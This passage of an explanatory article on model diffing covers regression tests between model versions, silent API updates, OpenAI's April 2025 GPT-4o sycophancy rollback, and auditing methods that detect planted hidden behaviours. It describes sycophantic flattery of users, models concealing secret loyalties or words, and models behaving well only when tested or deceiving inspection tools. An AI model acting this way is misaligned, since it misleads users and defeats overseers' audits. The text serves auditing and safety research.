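# Model diffing: finding what changed between a base model and its fine-tuned or updated versions

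## What it means to compare two versions of a model

Model diffing means comparing two related AI models to find and describe how they differ. The name comes from software, where a "diff" is a list of the lines that changed between two versions of a program. One of the two models is the reference model, usually the previous release or the model before some further training.

The comparison has two main uses. The first is regression testing, which checks that a new version still does well what the old version did well. For instance, a company whose product runs on a language model wants to know before it updates which customer requests the new version will get wrong. The second is safety auditing, the search for harmful tendencies or hidden aims that training has put into a model, on purpose or by accident. The auditor often has no list of things to test for, but can look for odd differences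 from the earlier version. Comparing versions helps in both cases because a standard evaluation measures only the abilities and dispositions its designers had in mind, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### How training leaves pairs to compare

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts.

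Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller set of data or rewards. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and then use preference tuning, which trains it on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, such as those that reach the right result in a maths problem.

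The Allen Institute for AI documented its Olmo 3 models unusually well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, from a mix rich in long documents. The team then trained one model to reason at length before answering, another to reply briefly, and a third by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base. They published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage.

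Neighbouring checkpoints make a natural pair to compare because only one training stage separates them. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes the way models read out what they represent, compares successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The effect of reinforcement learning need not mean the same thing in two model families, because the order of the stages varies. OLMo 2 went through preference tuning before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through it afterwards. Comparing the base model with the finished one combines the effects of all the stages, and sometimes even this comparison is impossible because the base model isn't public, as with the widely used open model Qwen 3 32B.

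Updates after release create more pairs of versions to compare. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses its customers' interactions as rewards for further reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company ships an improved checkpoint several times a day.

### A model that learned to bake

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fine-tuned small open models on synthetic documents full of false facts. One set of documents was about cakes, and its false facts included an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The cake model is a convenient example for introducing the remaining terms.

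Before a model picks a token, it gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The simplest comparison subtracts one model's logit from the other's:

logit difference = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the base model

Suppose we give both models a football report, and the logit for "cake" is 3 higher in the cake model while the other logits barely differ. The probability of "cake" is then about 20 times higher, since *e*³ ≈ 20. A probability of one in 100,000 would become one in 5,000. Nobody reading the model's football reports would notice the change, but subtracting the logits makes it plain.

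Between the input and the logits, the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries. To make such lists easier to read, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation *a* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

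a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept. If the dictionary had a latent for baking, we would expect it to be stronger in the cake model, perhaps even on the football report.

Steering adds or subtracts a direction in a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. It replaces the activation *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. Minder and colleagues took the average difference between the two models' activations on random web text and added it to the cake model's activations while it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model wrote text with a heading that introduced it as a cake-baking method.

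### Where the idea came from

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) brought the phrase "model diffing" to a wider public. It gives Hubinger's own interpretation of the views of Olah, who at the time led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The proposal was to compare models systematically and describe their differences in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changes during training.

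Hubinger classed model diffing as a form of feedback during training, but Olah's most important reason for looking inside networks was to audit them before deployment. If an audit shows that a model has learned the wrong thing, its makers can throw it away and try again, at least as long as the model is not actively deceiving the inspection tools.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem of model diffing to the Clarity team in 2018 and compare it to code review. Programmers rarely reread a whole program after an update because they can review just the changes. A safety review might likewise concentrate on how a model differs from one already in use. This assumes that someone examined the earlier model properly and found it acceptable.

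A programmer can read a software diff directly. Subtracting one model's weights from another's records the change just as exactly, but the result is a list of perhaps billions of small numbers. Most of the effort in model diffing goes into translating that list into something a person can check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes older work on comparing networks as mostly concerned with a different question, how similar two networks' representations are. Some researchers use the term "model diffing" only for changes inside the model, while Kempf and colleagues apply it to differences in what the models write.

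### Why the change should be easier to read than the model

Model diffing starts from the premise that the changes made by fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*). Lindsey and colleagues find earlier results somewhat encouraging, since fine-tuned models seem to use mechanisms similar to those of their base models, and SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned variants. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, go a little further and suppose that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviours the model already had.

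Whether fine-tuning is small relative to pretraining has to be checked for each pair of models. It was small for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which spent about 47 days in base training and nine in all later training. Its developers then continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added 4,704 GPU-days, or about 12 percent of what the main pretraining run had used. By contrast, Cursor reports that 85 percent of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a general move among leading developers from ever more pretraining to large amounts of reinforcement learning on a pretrained model.

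Even when fine-tuning changes a model only a little, the change can have wide effects and be hard to interpret. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces of ordinary chat tuning, where the training data are much more varied, using the technique that had easily exposed the cake model.

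Subtracting one model from another also hides whatever the two share. Dumas, Minder and Nanda remark that base models can probably already show faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that fine-tuning changes how often and when these appear. If the reference model was as sycophantic as the new one, the comparison will show no difference, even though the new model has the fault.

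### Four places to compare

| Level | What the comparison uses | Access it needs | What the cake training might leave there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Both models' replies to the same prompts | Permission to send prompts | A wrong oven temperature |
| Logits | Scores for each next token on the same text | The scores themselves, and a shared tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) | A higher score for "cake" in unrelated text |
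| Activations | Internal numbers at chosen layers on the same text | The ability to run both models and read their internals | A shift towards baking |
| Weights | The stored numbers | Both sets of weights, normally with the same architecture | Larger changes in some layers than in others |

A model's weights and input together determine its activations, the activations determine the logits, and the model samples its answer from the logits. Someone who has the weights can therefore compare two models at all four levels, while a customer of a closed model may be able to compare only their answers. For that case, Kempf and colleagues have a language model read pairs of answers, group the differences and describe them in plain words.

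Comparing the models' internals also picks up changes that have not appeared in any answer, including many that never will. Three of the four comparisons depend on the text the models are given, so a behaviour that appears only in one language may be missed if the sample is all English. Comparing weights avoids this problem, but weight differences are the hardest to relate to behaviour. Subtracting activations normally requires two models whose activations have the same length, but a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, can compare models without meeting that requirement.

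### How researchers score a method

When Dumas, Minder and Nanda compared base and chat models, they couldn't tell which method came closest to finding everything that chat training changes, because nobody has the full list. The Clarity team already had a way around this problem in 2019, called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools.

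Researchers now use the term "model organism" for a model they deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can score detection methods. The cake model is one example, and Minder and colleagues used 33, built from seven models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had been trained on bad advice such as risky financial tips, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

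An AI agent running on GPT-5 played the second researcher. It received the results of the comparison and could send a limited number of prompts to both models before writing down what it thought the training had been about. A smaller model, given the true answer and a marking scheme, then graded the guess from 1 to 5. For the cake model, naming the general topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific facts such as the oven temperature. To find out what the comparison contributed, the researchers gave a second agent ordinary answers from the models and let it prompt them, but withheld the internal evidence.

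The agent with the internal evidence and five questions reached at least grade 2 on 91 percent of the organisms. The agent without the evidence did so on 39 percent, even with 50 questions. For grade 4 and above, the figures were 30 percent and 1 percent.

Those numbers overstate how well the method works, because Minder and colleagues' model organisms were trained on documents that all shared one subject, which leaves an unnaturally strong mark. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged above grade 2. In *AuditBench*, Conmy and colleagues (2026) offer a harder and more varied set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked. They found that some tools that do well in isolation fail to improve the agent's results, so it matters whether a paper scores the tool alone or an agent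 using it. Kocher and colleagues report both the share of surfaced tokens that are relevant to the training and the grade of an agent that has seen those tokens.

A correct guess about the training doesn't show that the model uses the difference a method found. If adding a direction to the model's activations reliably brings out the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction influences it. Minder and colleagues also tried removing the difference. As a fine-tuned model read text, they replaced the part of its activation along that direction with the base model's value. Prediction got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models and better on ordinary text in two. The direction evidently helped with the training documents and hurt elsewhere, which fits their suspicion of overfitting. In the third model, Gemma 3 1B, even replacements along unrelated directions made prediction worse,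 so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

Barez and colleagues advise treating any latent that seems to belong to only one model as a hypothesis. For example, an SAE might find a latent for confessing past faults in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. The fine-tuned model may still not use that latent, and the original may contain another direction that would steer it into confessing just as well. Steering can also mislead, because pushing along one direction can affect several concepts at once and produce the expected behaviour in an unintended way.

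## Comparing the answers two versions give

The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to give both the same prompts and look at their answers. Most of this work is regression testing, in which the tester already knows which tasks matter. Newer research uses language models to search the answers for differences that nobody thought to test for.

### How a regression test works

Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customers' emails into refunds, complaints and new orders, and the supplier releases a new version. To decide whether to adopt it, the shop needs a fixed set of prompts, answers from both versions, a grader and a threshold for switching.

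*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite of prompts that covers the system's core workflows and known failures. The suite has to stay the same across versions, because an easier batch of emails would make the new version seem better than it is. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores the test set with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

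The shop then runs both versions on every prompt, with the same instructions and settings, and saves the answers. Once a supplier retires the old model, the saved answers are the only reference left.

A grader marks each answer. For sorting emails, this can be a program that compares the chosen category with the correct one. For code, it can be a program that runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small programs that check the output for known inputs. Free text is harder to grade, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. Two good replies to a complaint can have almost no sentences in common, so the grader shouldn't require identical text. In the risk-based framework, the grader instead looks for broken constraints, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data.

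The shop should write down its release threshold before it sees the results. It might refuse the update if the new version missorts more than 2 percent of the emails the old version sorted correctly, or even one refund request. *Alteron* reports a small trial on four versions of a classifier, in which 81 comparisons found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Only one of the 16 came from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

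The risk-based framework reruns the test suite when there is a new model version, and also when someone changes the prompt templates, the way the system ranks the documents it retrieves, or much of the document collection.

A test can find only the regressions its grader checks for. *ReCatcher* (2025), a framework for testing models that write Python, checks code quality and running time as well as correctness. It found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) includes a small manual check of several Claude models, which found mostly formatting problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Such an answer may be correct in substance but still crash the program that receives it.

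A regression test measures what a model does with particular prompts, which can differ from what it is able to do. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84 to 51 percent between its March and June versions. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) recounts Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that a model may have an ability and fail to show it on a given prompt. This objection matters for claims about a model's abilities. It matters less to the shop because, even if the model still has the ability, emails will go to the wrong place until someone rewrites the prompt.

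### Why a better average can still do harm

Suppose the shop's test has 1,000 emails. The old version sorts 850 correctly and the new one 860, so accuracy has gone up by one percentage point. Here are the same results email by email:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

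The new version correctly handles 60 emails that the old version got wrong, but it gets 50 wrong that the old version got right. Each of those 50 is called a negative flip. The shop may not care if they are scattered at random, but if most of them are refund requests from one country, it has a problem that doesn't show up in the average.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), divides the losses by all the items, which gives 50/1,000, or 5 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the items the old version got right, which gives 50/850, or 5.9 percent. The two rates differ more when the old version was less accurate. If it had sorted only 400 emails correctly, the same 50 losses would be 5 percent by the first formula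 and 12.5 percent by the second.

Even the one-point improvement is doubtful. The usual way to check it is McNemar's test, which leaves out the 890 emails on which both versions were right or both were wrong, and weighs the gains against the losses among the other 110:

χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (60 − 50)² / (60 + 50) ≈ 0.9

If neither version were better, each changed email would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test would then give a value above 3.84, the usual cut-off, about 5 percent of the time by chance. It would give 0.9 or more about a third of the time, so this result does not establish an improvement. With 110 changed emails, the shop would need a split of at least 66 to 44 to pass the cut-off.

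The value can be low even when many answers have changed. A larger change, with 300 items gained and 290 lost, would give a value of only 0.2. The shop should therefore report the flips alongside the test and read some of the lost emails.

Flips on this scale happen in real updates. Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 in the same way for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose from 72.74 percent with Llama 1 to 72.91 percent with Llama 2, but 10.27 percent of the items flipped from right to wrong. They then trained Llama 2 further, pushing it towards the old model's probabilities where it predicted the wrong token and keeping it close to the ordinary update's probabilities elsewhere. This cut the negative flips by about 40 percent and raised accuracy to 79.53 percent. The method helped much less where the new model was far better than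 the old one, since there was less worth copying. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses the same problem in image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method is meant to preserve the old categories' margins over competing categories.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, question by question. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Accuracy rose from 44.9 to 47.7 percent, with the new model reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It gained in physics, economics and psychology but lost ground in law, so a law firm that updated because of the higher average would have made a bad choice. Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change is low, since a shift of two answers in ten is enough for this pair. But half of the changed questions shifted by at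 least nine answers in ten, which noise can't easily explain.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict which requests would flip across six updates of small open models. One of their examples is an ordinary arithmetic problem. A teacher has 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students paying $15 each. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated the week's takings as $7,425, but Qwen 3 answered $2,925, which is the total for Saturday and only one weekday.

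Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice questions fell largely on those the old model was barely getting right, but this was hardly true of code. For multiple choice, the new model's confidence was the best predictor of a flip, but it depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly. On a test called MMLU-Pro, it ranked a flip above a non-flip 82 to 85 percent of the time with that knowledge and 59 to 63 percent without it, where guessing would score 50 percent.

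They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. This clearly improved results in only one of the three cases they describe most closely, where the gain was 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old model also gets some of those requests wrong. For now, a company has to find its flips by testing.

### How far scores move when nothing has changed

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same version can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Arnob ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 school maths problems, and accuracy ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 percent. Treating a gap of 3 points as a regression would have produced false alarms in 10 of the 45 possible comparisons between runs. A paired test, which compares the runs problem by problem, produced no false alarms.

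Turning off the randomness reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the answer to one of the 150 problems still changed across five runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware.

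Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which arises because a test contains only some of the questions it might have contained:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces the prediction noise. It does nothing about the data noise, since a test that happens to be heavy on law questions stays that way however often one runs it. Giving both versions the same questions does help, as the formula for the difference between them shows:

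Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here *A* and *B* are the two versions' scores on the same question. When both versions tend to fail on the same hard questions, the covariance is large, which reduces the variance of the difference.

Wang calculates this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them. If a tester compares only overall scores, the models must differ by about 11 points for the result to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Arnob's estimates for the maths problems are similar. With one run of 150 problems, the smallest change he could reliably detect was about 8 points, and with ten runs of 500 problems it was 1.4.

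Many published differences between versions are smaller than that. A company that sees a two-point drop in a single test run has learned very little.

Noise affects the count of flips too. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared a single temperature-zero run with the results of ten sampled runs. The single run showed 329 changed questions, but 83 of these had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

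The shop can estimate how many of its 50 lost emails are due to noise by running the old version twice and counting the answers that flip between the two runs. If 40 emails are lost from the first run to the second, the update probably caused few of the 50 losses.

### Updates that nobody announced

A regression test is only useful if someone knows when to run it. Many customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the supplier's servers, and they can't see which model is running there. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that sell API access and seven companies that host other developers' models. All nine developers offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several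 successive models since May 2024. Its changelog records at least one of these changes, but the customer's software would have gone on calling the same name. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. In documentation cited by Arnob, Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a model's name but warns that the routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change. In August 2025, faults in these surrounding systems made some of Anthropic's models perform worse, and in the worst hour the company misrouted 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Its evaluations did not detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

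Outsiders can watch for such changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the scores for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had disclosed. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, where customers might have expected the most stability. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Of the providers the researchers contacted, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

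An alarm of this sort shows that something changed, but not whether the answers got worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames change detection as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are unchanged. The sensible response to an alarm is to rerun the regression suite.

Without this kind of monitoring, it is easy to mistake noise for an update. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the infrastructure may have silently changed. A single failure could just as well be ordinary variation between runs.

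### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

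In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), goes through the tests one by one.

Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed datasets for maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

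The warnings came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as an extra reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, which separate tests of each change could not have shown.

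OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI gave no sycophancy scores for either version, so outsiders can't judge how large the change was or how easily a dedicated test would have caught it.

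### Searching for changes nobody thought to test

The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off were comparing versions without a checklist, and researchers have tried to automate that kind of comparison. VibeCheck (Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to find and measure qualitative differences between models' answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences with a sparse autoencoder. Kempf and colleagues adapted both methods and compared them.

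Each method starts with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and one answer to each prompt from both models. It then produces a list of hypotheses of the form "model A does X more than model B".

The LLM-based method, which follows VibeCheck, works like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
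2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" end up together. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups descriptions whose embeddings lie close together.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash sums up each group as a single testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
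4. The program restores the names and credits the behaviour to whichever model most of the descriptions named. It discards the group if that model's share is under 65 percent.

The SAE-based method doesn't look inside the two models either. It gives their answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and reads that model's activations:

1. Llama processes each prompt together with an answer. Jiang and colleagues had given it only the answers, but "Yes, you should do it" means one thing after a question about helping a friend and another after a question about hurting one.
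2. For each latent in the SAE's dictionary, a program records the highest strength anywhere in the answer. Anything above zero counts as active.
3. The program works out how often each latent is active in one model's answers and in the other's, and keeps the latents with the largest gaps.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes better labels for these latents, using texts that do and don't activate them, and condenses the labels into 40 hypotheses.

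A hypothesis might fit only the answers that suggested it, so Kempf and colleagues check each one on 500 new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as the judge. It sees the two answers in random order, doesn't know which model the hypothesis names, and decides which answer shows the behaviour more, or that neither does. Suppose that out of *n* pairs the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis *c* times and the other model *w* times. Then:

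frequency = (c + w) / n

accuracy = c / (c + w)

Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis picks the right model. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score equivalent to (c − w)/n, where c and w are the numbers of pairs in which the hypothesis picks the right and wrong model, and n is the total number of pairs. This score equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that distinguishes the answers in 10 percent of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that distinguishes them in every pair but points to the right model 55 percent of the time.

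Kempf and colleagues tried the methods on two model organisms and one real update. Some of the differences that the LLM-based method found were:

| Changed model | Difference from the reference model | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
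| Gemma 2 9B, trained to assume the user is a woman | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| | Makes up specific, confident information | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, preview release | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |

With Qwen, both methods found the harmful advice. The frequency of 3.4 percent corresponds to 17 of the 500 prompts. All 17 verdicts were correct, but with so few cases the true accuracy could still be about 80 percent. On the single combined score, the harmful advice would get 0.03 and the shorter answers 0.73. An auditor sorting by that score would find the dangerous change far below the trivial one, which is a good reason to keep frequency and accuracy separate. Frequency also depends heavily on wording. The SAE-based method described the advice more loosely, as potentially harmful or against common best practice, and the judge found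 that in 17.2 percent of pairs.

Both methods missed that the Gemma model had learned to assume the user was female. They reported shorter answers, repetition and other signs of lower quality, which were real side effects of the training. The model did make the assumption when the researchers asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but WildChat contains few questions like that. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even when the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those prompts from each model, fewer than 7 percent assumed a woman, and the trained model did so no more often than the original. A larger set of 513 promising prompts gave the same result.

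The judge was also unreliable on this subject. Two travel articles advised modest dress "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female reader.

The Gemini comparison is closest to what a customer would want. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods reported that the preview used more headings, lists and tables, changes Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed the change by counting. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. An accuracy benchmark would not detect these changes, but a company that shows the answers as plain text would soon get complaints from its users.

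Real updates seem harder to describe than planted changes. For the two model organisms, each method's hypotheses averaged above 87 percent accuracy. For Gemini, the average fell to 63 percent with the LLM-based method and 72 percent with the SAE-based one. Some individual findings held up well, including the one about tables, but many others were not much better than guesses.

The methods otherwise performed about equally, and differed mainly in how they described changes. For example, the LLM-based method reported that the Gemini preview organises information in tables, while the SAE-based one reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to make tables in plain text. The SAE-based method didn't report that the Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, but it was the only one to explicitly identify the extra mathematical notation in Gemini. The LLM-based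 method is probably the better starting point for someone with time for only one, because it needs no SAE and its descriptions are easier to act on.

### What the answers leave out

Better prompts would probably have exposed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, but someone would have had to suspect the assumption to write them, and an open-ended search is meant to work without such suspicions. Rare behaviour is also hard to find, since something that happens once in 10,000 answers will most likely be missing from a sample of 1,000.

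A short list of findings does not show that little has changed, because the frequency and accuracy scores apply only to the hypotheses a method generates. Kempf and colleagues do not think either method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

Comparing answers also doesn't show why a model changed. If the new version stops answering a chemistry question, it may have lost the knowledge or learned to withhold it. The reply could be identical in both cases, but a safety auditor would want to treat them very differently. Similarly, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give the same answers in that test as one that always behaves well.

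Sampling answers is an inefficient way to measure small shifts in probability. The cake model continues the football report with "cake" only about once in 5,000 samples, whereas comparing the two models' logits shows the change after a single pass through each.

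## Comparing the scores two versions give each next token

Logits give more information than samples because they include a score for every token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, while a sampled answer shows only one token at each position.

Chauvin and colleagues also tested how much the scores add. They made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights, and then tried to tell each version from its original. They send both models the one-letter prompt they used to monitor commercial models for silent updates, repeat this ten times, and average the log-probability of each top candidate for the first token. They then average the absolute differences between the two models across tokens. They shuffle the requests between the models to estimate how large this average gets by chance.

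The method ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A test on 100 algebra questions did so 87.8 percent of the time, and a comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts did so 67 percent of the time. The scores revealed changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Every method performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

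### Measuring the distance between two sets of scores

The standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and D is zero when the two versions agree exactly. To compare the versions on whole answers, one adds up the divergences at each token in an answer, then averages these totals over many answers that the new version writes.

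Each term in the KL divergence is weighted by the token's probability under the new version, so common words dominate. When "cake" rises from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000, the divergence at that position is about 0.0004. When an ordinary word rises from 30 to 40 percent, it is about 0.023, more than 50 times as much. The logit difference is larger for "cake", at 3, than for the ordinary word, at 0.44. KL divergence is a good summary of how much a model has changed overall, but a poor way to find a rare new behaviour.

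### Amplifying the difference

If training has made a bad answer slightly more likely, one way to see it is to exaggerate what training did. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath (2025), does this with a short formula. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and the technique now usually goes by the name logit diff amplification:

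amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "For chest pain you should…" and has only three possible next tokens. Fine-tuning raised the logit of "ignore" by 3 and left the other two unchanged.

| Next token | Logit before | Logit after | Amplified logit, α = 1 | Probability before | Probability after (α = 0) | Probability at α = 1 |
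|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| see | 5 | 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 84.4% |
| rest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| ignore | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.2% |

At α = 0 the formula returns the fine-tuned model, which picks "ignore" about once in 460 tries. At α = 1 the formula takes another step of the same size in the same direction, and "ignore" comes up about once in 24 tries.

To write a whole answer, the tester samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats. The arithmetic predates its use for auditing. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) traces it to DExperts, a 2021 method for steering a model away from toxic language.

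### Goodfire's three experiments

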